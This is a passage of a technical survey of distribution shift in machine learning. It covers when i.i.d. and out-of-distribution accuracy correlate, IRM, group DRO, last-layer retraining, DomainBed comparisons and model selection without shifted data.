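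ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 showed a smaller gap between their scores on the old and rebuilt test sets than ordinary CIFAR-10 models did, but the gap didn't disappear. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from fitting the original dataset and partly from the new pictures being harder for current networks, though people do about equally well on both sets.

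Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own. Suppose the model on the invented line with 99% i.i.d. and 96.4% OOD accuracy answered at random a fifth of the time on a ten-class task. Its scores would fall to 81.2% and 79.1%. The line predicts only 69.0% OOD accuracy for a model with 81.2% on the i.i.d. test, so the altered model would have an effective robustness of about ten points despite being worse in both settings. Miller and colleagues point out this problem and recommend that papers report both accuracies.

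### Shifts in a random direction

Learning theory does not require such a precise linear relationship between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy, so the relationship needs an explanation. The standard bounds limit how far apart the two accuracies can be when the distributions are close, but they do not imply that thousands of models should all fall on the same line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which this happens. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centres at +μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds β times a vector Δ of length 1 in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ, scaled to length 1, has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ on the original data. On the shifted data it has

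(α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ = (α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term on the right is the original probit accuracy multiplied by α/γ, and α/γ is the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is typically around 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so all the classifiers lie very close to a line with slope α/γ.

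This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Reversing a spurious correlation violates that assumption, because it moves the data directly against a feature that some classifiers rely on. For those classifiers θ·Δ is large and negative, while for others it is near zero, so the models' scores no longer fall on one line. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A dataset bias can have the same effect without an adversary, since training on biased data aligns θ with the biased direction.

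### Inverse correlations

If some models gain i.i.d. accuracy by using a feature that causes errors out of distribution, higher i.i.d. accuracy should sometimes come with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Earlier surveys of models had not found this pattern. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found it on the Camelyon17 dataset and argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the earlier surveys had tested too narrow a range of models.

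They started with ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained on the tumour images with different random seeds. For each network, they froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier on the network's features, and retrained that layer from scratch with ten new seeds. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a classifier after each one, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers trained by ERM.

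These classifiers were rather alike, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 24 copies of the last layer trained together under an extra penalty. For each image, the penalty compares the gradients of two copies, which show which features each copy's answer is sensitive to:

L = L_classification + λ · Σ (gradient of copy i) · (gradient of copy j),

where the sum runs over all images and all pairs of copies. The penalty is high when two copies respond to the same features, so training pushes them to use different ones. This produced another 24,000 classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies.

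Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, OOD accuracy first rose with i.i.d. accuracy and then, in many cases, fell, so the most accurate classifiers at the familiar hospitals were not the most accurate at the new one. The ordinary ERM classifiers also showed this decline, mostly as training went on, but their i.i.d. scores differed so little that it was hard to see without enlarging the plots.

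To show how a survey could miss this, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal i.i.d. accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, the usual sign of underspecification. Differences between the networks had obscured the trend within each one. An earlier survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line.

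Selecting models by i.i.d. accuracy hides the trend even more. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark whose makers tuned every method for the highest i.i.d. score and then reported no correlation between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy. Every method scored 98% to 99% on the i.i.d. test. This tuning would have excluded any model that gave up some i.i.d. accuracy for better OOD accuracy.

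The experiments on Camelyon17 do not show how often ordinary training leads to such a trade-off, because most of the classifiers were trained with a method designed to make them unusual. The researchers therefore trained standard models, without the diversity penalty, on five other datasets.

| Dataset | Shift or target measure | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group of bird and background | Clear trade-off |
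| Subject categories of scientific abstracts | Later years | Clear trade-off |
| Toxic comments | Worst group of label and identity | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Other years | Mostly positive, small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmission | Other years | Mostly positive |

They count inverse patterns in four of the five. The first two are the strongest cases, because within a single training run the epoch with the best i.i.d. score did not have the best OOD score. A developer who stopped training at the i.i.d. peak would have kept a worse model for the shifted data. The yearbook result is much weaker, but its small trade-off occurs among the best models, which developers have to choose between.

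Teney and colleagues also found negative correlations between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy in earlier papers whose authors had not pointed them out. On three benchmarks for natural language inference, where surface cues are strong and the OOD tests are built so that those cues no longer work, methods with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse on the shifted data. In similar experiments on question answering, where the shifts were milder, the correlation was positive.

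### A noisy copy of the label

Teney and colleagues explain the trade-off with a linear model in which spurious features are noisy copies of the label. In its simplest form, a core feature x predicts a numerical label y up to an error ε, and a spurious feature s is the label plus noise:

y = x + ε and s = y + α·n.

Only the size of the noise, α, differs between the training data and the shifted data. If α changes enough, adding a spurious feature provably lowers the i.i.d. error and raises the OOD error.

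This example shows roughly how much is enough. Let ε and n both have variance 1, and let α be 0.5 in training. The best prediction from x alone is x, with an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is x + 0.8(s − x), with an error of 0.2. If α later changes but the weight stays at 0.8, the errors are as follows.

| Noise α in the test data | Error using x only | Error using x and s |
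|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

When the noise doubles, the model that uses the spurious feature gets worse but still beats the other one. On a benchmark with this shift, relying on s would improve accuracy on both tests. The trade-off appears only once α exceeds about 1.22. Teney and colleagues accordingly order the patterns by the size of the shift, with positive correlations under mild shifts, inverse correlations under larger ones, and poor performance from every model under extreme ones. They call this ordering informal, and the effect of a shift also depends on its direction, because a large shift in an irrelevant direction would not change the ranking.

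The error ε plays the same role here as the flipped labels in Colored MNIST. Without ε, the best weight for s would be zero.

### Memorised label errors

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, varied the share of wrong labels in a version of Colored MNIST and trained networks until they fitted every training label. I.i.d. and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as i.i.d. accuracy rose when many were.

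They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world correlated with the label. With correct labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, the correlation was negative among networks that fitted all the training labels. It remained positive, though weaker than with clean labels, among networks that did not fit all the corrupted labels because they were smaller, more strongly regularised or stopped early.

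The explanation resembles the one Puli and colleagues gave for memorised exceptions. Core features can't account for a wrong label, so a network that fits one has to use *nuisance features*, parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. The effects of the many small weights on these features mostly cancel out on i.i.d. data, but can add up when a distribution shift changes the features.

Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 0.1 on each of 50 nuisance features, and a shift moves each feature independently by an average of 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score, with a standard deviation of 1. The total score then drops by 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. An example that was correctly classified with a score of 2 is now misclassified about 76% of the time. With 100 such features, the average drop is 5, the standard deviation is 1, and the example is misclassified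 more than 99% of the time.

Sanyal and colleagues ran simulations with 300 features, only one of them relevant. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, more training data improved i.i.d. accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more of the nuisance features. Without wrong labels, more data improved both accuracies.

In this account, as in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the direction of the shift is crucial. The inverse correlation was strongest when the shift pointed directly opposite to the classifier's weights, and it turned positive as the shift approached a right angle to them. A corruption probability of 0.5 is far beyond what a careful dataset builder would accept, and the inverse correlation appeared in the satellite experiment only when the data had both the wrong labels and the link between region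 and label. The results show that the line can reverse under conditions that are common separately, but they don't show that it usually does.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Two papers from 2025 question what the correlation between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy means, even where it holds. On many popular OOD benchmarks, plain ERM is hard to beat, and models with better i.i.d. accuracy also tend to have better OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks cannot reveal the harm done by spurious correlations, so the results do not show that such harm is rare in practice.

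They call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shift does not make the spurious correlation harmful. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for a conflict between the training objective and OOD accuracy. When ERM favours a shortcut that fails on the OOD test, the objective is misspecified in Teney and colleagues' sense, but the benchmark is not misspecified by the first definition.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a closely related condition, that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough compared with the noise. The worked case above shows why weakening these correlations may not be enough. A test set with α = 1 is shifted, and every model that uses s loses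 accuracy on it, but those models still score higher than a model that ignores s. They score lower than that model only on the test set with α = 2.

The same holds for the animal photographs from earlier. If the background fits the animal in 60% of the shifted photographs instead of 90%, the model that uses it as a fallback drops from 98% to 92% accuracy but still beats the model that guesses, which stays at 90%. Researchers would call this test out of distribution, but it would still reward relying on the background.

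Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold, so they treat its presence as a warning sign. It still appeared in most of the leading OOD datasets they audited, which suggests that those datasets are misspecified for testing reliance on spurious correlations. They list the few that pass and recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the usual correlations without anyone designing the change.

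A linear relationship between i.i.d. and out-of-distribution scores does not prove that a shift is harmless, because it also depends on which models the researchers test. Suppose every model uses the background when it can't read the shape, and the models differ only in how often they can read it. A model that reads the shape in 80% of photographs scores 98% on the i.i.d. test and 82% when the backgrounds reverse. One that reads it in 90% scores 99% and 91%. The scores on the two tests rise together, even though the shift lowers both models' accuracy. An audit therefore needs models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees, and Teney and colleagues' experience with Camelyon17 suggests that ordinary collections of models may not include them.

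Whether a test is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. The satellite test is a sound way to estimate how well a model will label images from later years, if future changes resemble those between 2013 and 2016. But it may not show whether the model relies on something that would fail under a different change.

### What an average can hide

A benchmark can show a linear relationship between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy overall even if it contains a harmful shift for some of its examples. Suppose model A is right on 80% of examples everywhere. Model B is right on 90% of the examples in four fifths of the OOD set and 50% of those in the remaining fifth. B's overall OOD accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, so B ranks above A despite trailing it by 30 points on that fifth. If B also had the higher i.i.d. score, the pair would look consistent with accuracy on the line.

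*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a program for finding such subsets. Jarvis describes the procedure in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then recorded each model's accuracy there and which examples from a second setting it got right. OODSelect searches the second set for examples that the models with the highest i.i.d. accuracy tend to get wrong.

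Trying every subset would be impossible, because even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets, so OODSelect uses gradients. A search of this kind can give each example a weight between 0 and 1, rather than simply including or excluding it, and adjust the weights step by step until higher i.i.d. accuracy correlates with lower accuracy on the weighted examples.

On widely used benchmarks, the program found subsets with this inverse relation that sometimes made up more than half of the OOD set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. The largest figure comes from chest X-rays at a second hospital, where models that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest.

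The size of the subset on which B does worse than A does not measure the harm. If that subset is very large, B's average loss on it must be fairly small for B to stay ahead overall. When B does worse on 75% of the patients, its average gain on the other 25% must be more than three times its average loss. For instance, it could lose 5 points on the 75% and gain 20 on the rest. If the subset is only 6% of the patients, B can do much worse on it and still score higher overall.

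A subset might also behave like this because its examples are hard. To avoid confusing difficulty with spurious correlation, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues separated out the examples that models most often misclassified. A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation could also find a subset that shows one by chance. The researchers report that the subsets are semantically coherent, which counts against this explanation, because a chance selection would be unlikely to favour patients with the same condition.

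Wrong labels in the OOD set are harder to dismiss. If a label is wrong, a better model will match it less often and so appear to do worse. Systematic labelling errors for one condition could therefore produce a coherent subset on which OOD scores fall as i.i.d. scores rise, even if the models use no shortcut. Such errors are very unlikely to explain a subset containing three quarters of a hospital's patients, but for a small subset it would be worth having a specialist check the labels before attributing the relation to a shortcut.

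### How far to trust the line

Defenders of the ordinary test can still argue that shifts in practice are mostly mild. Teney and colleagues cite an explanation along these lines by Mania and Sra, who argue that i.i.d. and out-of-distribution scores fall on a line when examples are about as likely in the shifted data as in the original data, and when a weaker model seldom gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. The satellite images support this defence because their shift, the passage of a few years, is one that deployed systems face.

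But the choice of benchmarks limits this evidence. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. If so, a survey of those datasets would find mostly mild shifts even if harmful ones are common elsewhere. Shifts in ordinary medical data, which nobody designed to be adversarial, harmed the performance of classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumonia.

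The two sides disagree less about the data than about what to infer from them. In a setting much like one where the line is known to hold, it is reasonable to choose the model with the higher i.i.d. score, and this will usually give better average accuracy. The line is much weaker evidence that the chosen model avoids shortcuts or will do better for every group of patients. It is still unknown how often i.i.d. and OOD accuracy conflict, and Teney and colleagues say this is hard to estimate. They recommend tracking several measures, including accuracy on more than one distribution, instead of assuming a positive correlation. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, the lead author of both 2025 papers, criticises the field's tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

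The dispute also affects how to interpret comparisons between training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods designed for shifts. On a benchmark where the spurious feature still helps after the shift, a method that successfully ignores it loses accuracy, so ERM should score higher. ERM's good results on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that the other methods don't work.

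## Training methods that use more than one distribution

A single i.i.d. sample doesn't show which features are spurious, so a training method needs outside information to determine which ones to ignore. Methods differ mainly in what information they add. The easiest to add is the developer's own knowledge. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* describes data augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on randomly recoloured images, for example, can learn little from colour, but this works only if the developer already suspects that colour is a spurious feature.

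Unlabelled examples from the place where people will use the model are also easy to collect, but they may reveal that the data has changed without showing which feature to trust. In the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, shape and colour point to different labels in 70% of the images, compared with 32.5% in the pooled training data. A developer could notice this change without labels, but could not tell which feature had become less reliable, because the figure would also be 70% if colour were still right 85% of the time and shape had dropped to 21%.

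Methods that use unlabelled images from the new setting therefore need an assumption about the labels. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) assume that the relation between input and label in the new setting is a mixture of the relations found in several sources, and they train the model to perform well under the worst plausible mixture. They report better results than earlier methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, especially when unlabelled images are scarce.

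### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues label each example with the environment, or data source, it came from. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Background colour fails this requirement if it predicts cows better in one country than in another.

Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate requires finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version fixes the classifier instead. It multiplies the network's output Φ by a number w, sets w to 1, and checks whether a different value would have lowered the risk in any environment:

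Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The first term is the ordinary risk in environment e. The second term is zero when the network's confidence is right for that environment, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that follows colour on the pooled data learns a confidence of 85%, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The gradients are therefore about +0.087 and −0.087, and the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A network that follows shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so one level of confidence suits both and the penalty is zero. But the summed log loss is about 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape. If these were the only two rules available, the objective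 would be lower for shape only for λ above roughly 19.

Over ten runs, IRM averaged 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% when the colours were reversed. The network given only grey images scored about 73% in both settings. IRM came within a few points of that without anyone specifying that colour was the problem, though it did require a label for each image's environment.

### Where the penalty fails

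*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical penalty can allow a predictor that still depends on colour. In its example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The labels are −1 and +1, and the table gives half the average squared error of the best predictor under each objective, calculated for unlimited data.

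| Objective | First training environment | Second training environment | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a single multiplier w | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simplified version does worse than ERM in the test environment because its penalty uses a single multiplier, w, which adjusts only the overall level of confidence. The predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in both training environments, so no change to w would reduce the loss and the penalty is zero.

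This failure is milder than it looks in the table. All three trained predictors follow shape whenever the cues conflict, so each would classify 90% of the reversed images correctly. They differ only in confidence, which doesn't affect accuracy but does matter to a doctor using the predicted probability of disease.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found failures of IRM that do affect accuracy. Their model has core features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and spurious features, whose averages for each label vary between environments. They assume unlimited data from each training environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's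 constraint and have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

Colored MNIST is an unusually easy case because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature. X-rays from three hospitals could easily differ in exposure, positioning, equipment and dozens of other features.

The result is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one where the training data lie and like ERM almost everywhere else. It comes very close to the optimum of the penalised objective, yet its accuracy is near zero in a sufficiently distant environment where the spurious correlations reverse. This is possible because the penalty measures behaviour only on the training environments, and a flexible network can satisfy it there without behaving the same way elsewhere. The construction proves that a bad solution exists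 but does not show that gradient descent will find it, and gradient descent evidently did not find one on Colored MNIST.

### How different the environments must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when any method could use several environments to separate core features from spurious ones. For linear models with Gaussian data, they prove that no amount of data is enough if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. This result formalizes the problem with a random split, whose two parts are environments with the same distribution.

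When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number that carry core information, |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious features vary between them. Well below this threshold, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. Above it, the error shrinks as data accumulate. Halving γ means collecting four times as many examples from each environment, so two very different hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones.

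The formula also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. With 20 dimensions, four of them core, the researchers' condition for this requires at least 17 environments, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Fewer may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

In simulations of this size, a method correctly identified 20% of the core features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. Picking four of the 20 features at random would also find 20% of the core features on average, so the environments were practically useless at γ = 0.1.

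Even with enough data, the search for core features can take too long to be practical. A program can check all 4,845 ways to choose four core features from 20, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten from 1,000. Zhou and colleagues prove that for some problems with a single core direction, an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed with that amount, provided that a related problem of finding a sparse signal is as hard as they assume. The result holds even with just two environments.

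The assumption resembles well-known ones in computer science, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases. The researchers list several conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when a spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. They suggest measuring those changes before blaming the algorithm, and looking for more varied environments if the changes are small.

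### Group labels

Knowing the value of the spurious feature for each training example is more informative than knowing which source the example came from. In Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the background, and combining it with the type of bird divides the photographs into four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

An invented training set of 1,000 photographs shows why average accuracy neglects the small groups.

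| Group | Photographs | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 250 | 5% | 12.5 |

Average accuracy is about 96%, but worst-group accuracy is 50%. Correcting every error on waterbirds against land backgrounds would raise the average by only half a point, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) gives those errors little weight.

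Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the average with the largest group loss:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | g ].

Training keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. In the invented dataset, the ten waterbirds on land would soon receive most of the weight.

The choice of groups can change which feature the algorithm favours. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, minimising the worst group's error still favours colour, because colour is right 80% of the time in its worse environment and shape is right only 75% of the time in either. If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour, the algorithm favours shape, because a network that follows colour gets some groups entirely wrong, while shape is right 75% of the time in all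 of them.

Zhou and colleagues compared ERM, IRM and group DRO on their own versions of CelebA and Waterbirds. Either all training environments shared a strong spurious correlation, or there was no spurious correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strong correlation | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, no shared correlation | 89% | 90% | 91% |
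| Waterbirds, strong correlation | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, no shared correlation | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Group labels helped more than environment labels on the biased data. But ERM on unbiased data beat group DRO on biased data in both cases, so a developer who can collect better data should probably do that first.

Group DRO also has the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found with reweighting, because a very large network can memorise the small groups and bring their training loss close to zero.

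Somebody also has to provide the group labels, which is expensive for a known spurious feature and impossible for an unknown one. Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender describe, avoids these labels by first training a weaker model and then giving extra weight to the examples it got wrong. The weaker model is expected to rely on the shortcut, so its errors should be the examples where the shortcut fails. But they may also be blurred photographs or mislabelled examples, and giving those extra weight would encourage the memorisation that Sanyal and colleagues found harmful.

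### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, from Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, uses group labels only to assemble a small dataset in which the groups are equally common. It freezes all but the last layer of a network trained by ERM and retrains that layer on the balanced data. This is fast because the last layer only computes a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network extracts.

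The method also works as a diagnostic. Retraining the last layer changes only how the frozen features are weighted and adds no new ones. If the retrained classifier correctly classifies waterbirds on land, the frozen features must already have contained information about the bird, and the original last layer was giving too much weight to the background. Repairing such a network takes far less data than training a new one.

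Deep feature reweighting depends on the network already having the features it needs, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this varies between datasets. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained either its last layer or the whole network on images in some styles, and tested it on another style. They did not balance the groups, so this tests the features, not deep feature reweighting itself. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%. The network had apparently learned most of what it needed for photographs and product pictures from ImageNet, but not what it needed for line drawings.

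### Edited examples

In counterfactually augmented data, a person changes as little of a text as possible to reverse its label, and both versions go into the training set. The edits show directly which changes affect the label. Contrast sets use the same kind of edit for testing.

Suppose that 1,000 film reviews contain the word "romantic" and 80% of them are positive. If editors write a copy of each review with the sentiment reversed but "romantic" left in place, and the copies are added to the originals, the word appears equally often with both labels and no longer predicts the label. The same is true of every other feature the editors leave alone, including ones nobody had noticed. If they edit only 200 of the reviews, chosen at random, the share of positive reviews in the combined set falls only to 70%. The editors' habits can also introduce new cues, as happened when crowd workers wrote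 "never" to produce a contradiction.

For images, a program can make the edits. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) searches for a small change to an image that reverses the classifier's answer, then adds the altered image to the training data with its correct label. If adding a tag to a picture of a car changes the answer from "car" to "horse", the altered picture, labelled as a car, gives the training set the example it lacked, a tag without a horse. The correct label is the outside information here, because it has to come from a source other than the classifier.

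Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with group DRO, deep feature reweighting and two methods that find the direction of a spurious feature inside the network and suppress it. They tested the methods with little data and very strong correlations, conditions a hospital might face. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently and was the only one of the five that needed no group labels.

Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, which is one reason for caution about this ranking. Another is that the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. This made the comparison uniform, but people don't usually use group DRO this way.

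### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Papers that propose a method usually report that it beats ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested this by running ERM and eight specialised methods under identical conditions on seven image datasets, holding out one environment for testing each time. The experiment, called DomainBed, required training 45,900 networks.

ERM averaged 67.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%. The researchers also compared their ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and it did better on all four, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that these might also improve competing methods. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of papers that compare a carefully tuned new method with a neglected baseline.

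Because many such benchmarks may be misspecified, this result does not show that the specialised methods fail to remove shortcuts. Pretraining also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues argue that when the test images are photographs much like those in ImageNet, the score partly measures how well a method preserves what the network learned during pretraining. They recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all.

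In 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compared ERM with eight specialised methods, this time for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The comparison covered 95 tasks and used 7,402 networks. The last column of the table below shows how well the same kind of model performs when it trains on data from the test environment.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
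|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The researchers call the gains over ERM marginal, which seems too harsh for the kitchen and motor tasks. But the best method differs from task to task, and choosing it from eight after seeing the results inflates the scores in the third column. MBCD beat ERM by five points on kitchen actions with video and sound but came last on motor faults, so a developer with a new task would not know which method to choose.

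### Choosing a model without shifted data

All of these methods have hyperparameters, and choosing them by held-out accuracy on the training distribution again favours models that rely on the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, choosing this way favours a penalty weight λ too small to stop IRM from relying on colour.

DomainBed compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives accuracy on held-out environments, averaged over every choice of test environment.

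| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was almost 12 points more accurate than ERM when models were selected using data from the shifted test environment, but no more accurate when they were selected using data from the training environments. It had no advantage on the other six datasets, where it averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even when models were selected using test data.

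Choosing hyperparameters by leaving out one training environment at a time did worst on Colored MNIST, even though it imitates a distribution shift. This is probably because only two environments are available for training there. Leaving one out means training on a single environment, where colour is always the best predictor, so the results give little information about how a hyperparameter setting behaves when the model trains on both.

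"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that every such rule rests on an assumption about the shift that nobody can test in advance. The study allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test environment, because with unlimited access one could train on it. That concern applies more to benchmarks than to deployment. A developer who can get a few hundred labelled scans from a new hospital should use them to choose or train a model.

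Researchers can also peek at test data less openly, for instance by narrowing the range of settings after seeing earlier results. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each trained model on several environments, since settings that suit one by luck are less likely to suit them all. On three backgrounds from NICO++, using test data to choose settings inflated accuracy by 1.26 points when each background could have its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three shared them.

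Group labels do not remove the problem, because a validation set drawn from the same biased data contains very few exceptions. With only ten waterbirds on land, a worst-group accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so differences between settings would mostly be noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 photographs of waterbirds on land, and at the rate in the invented dataset, a developer would have to label about 10,000 photographs to find them. Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples from the small groups made tuning unreliable in their experiments. They note that earlier evaluations often used validation sets with plenty of these examples, which made the methods look easier to tune than they would be in practice.
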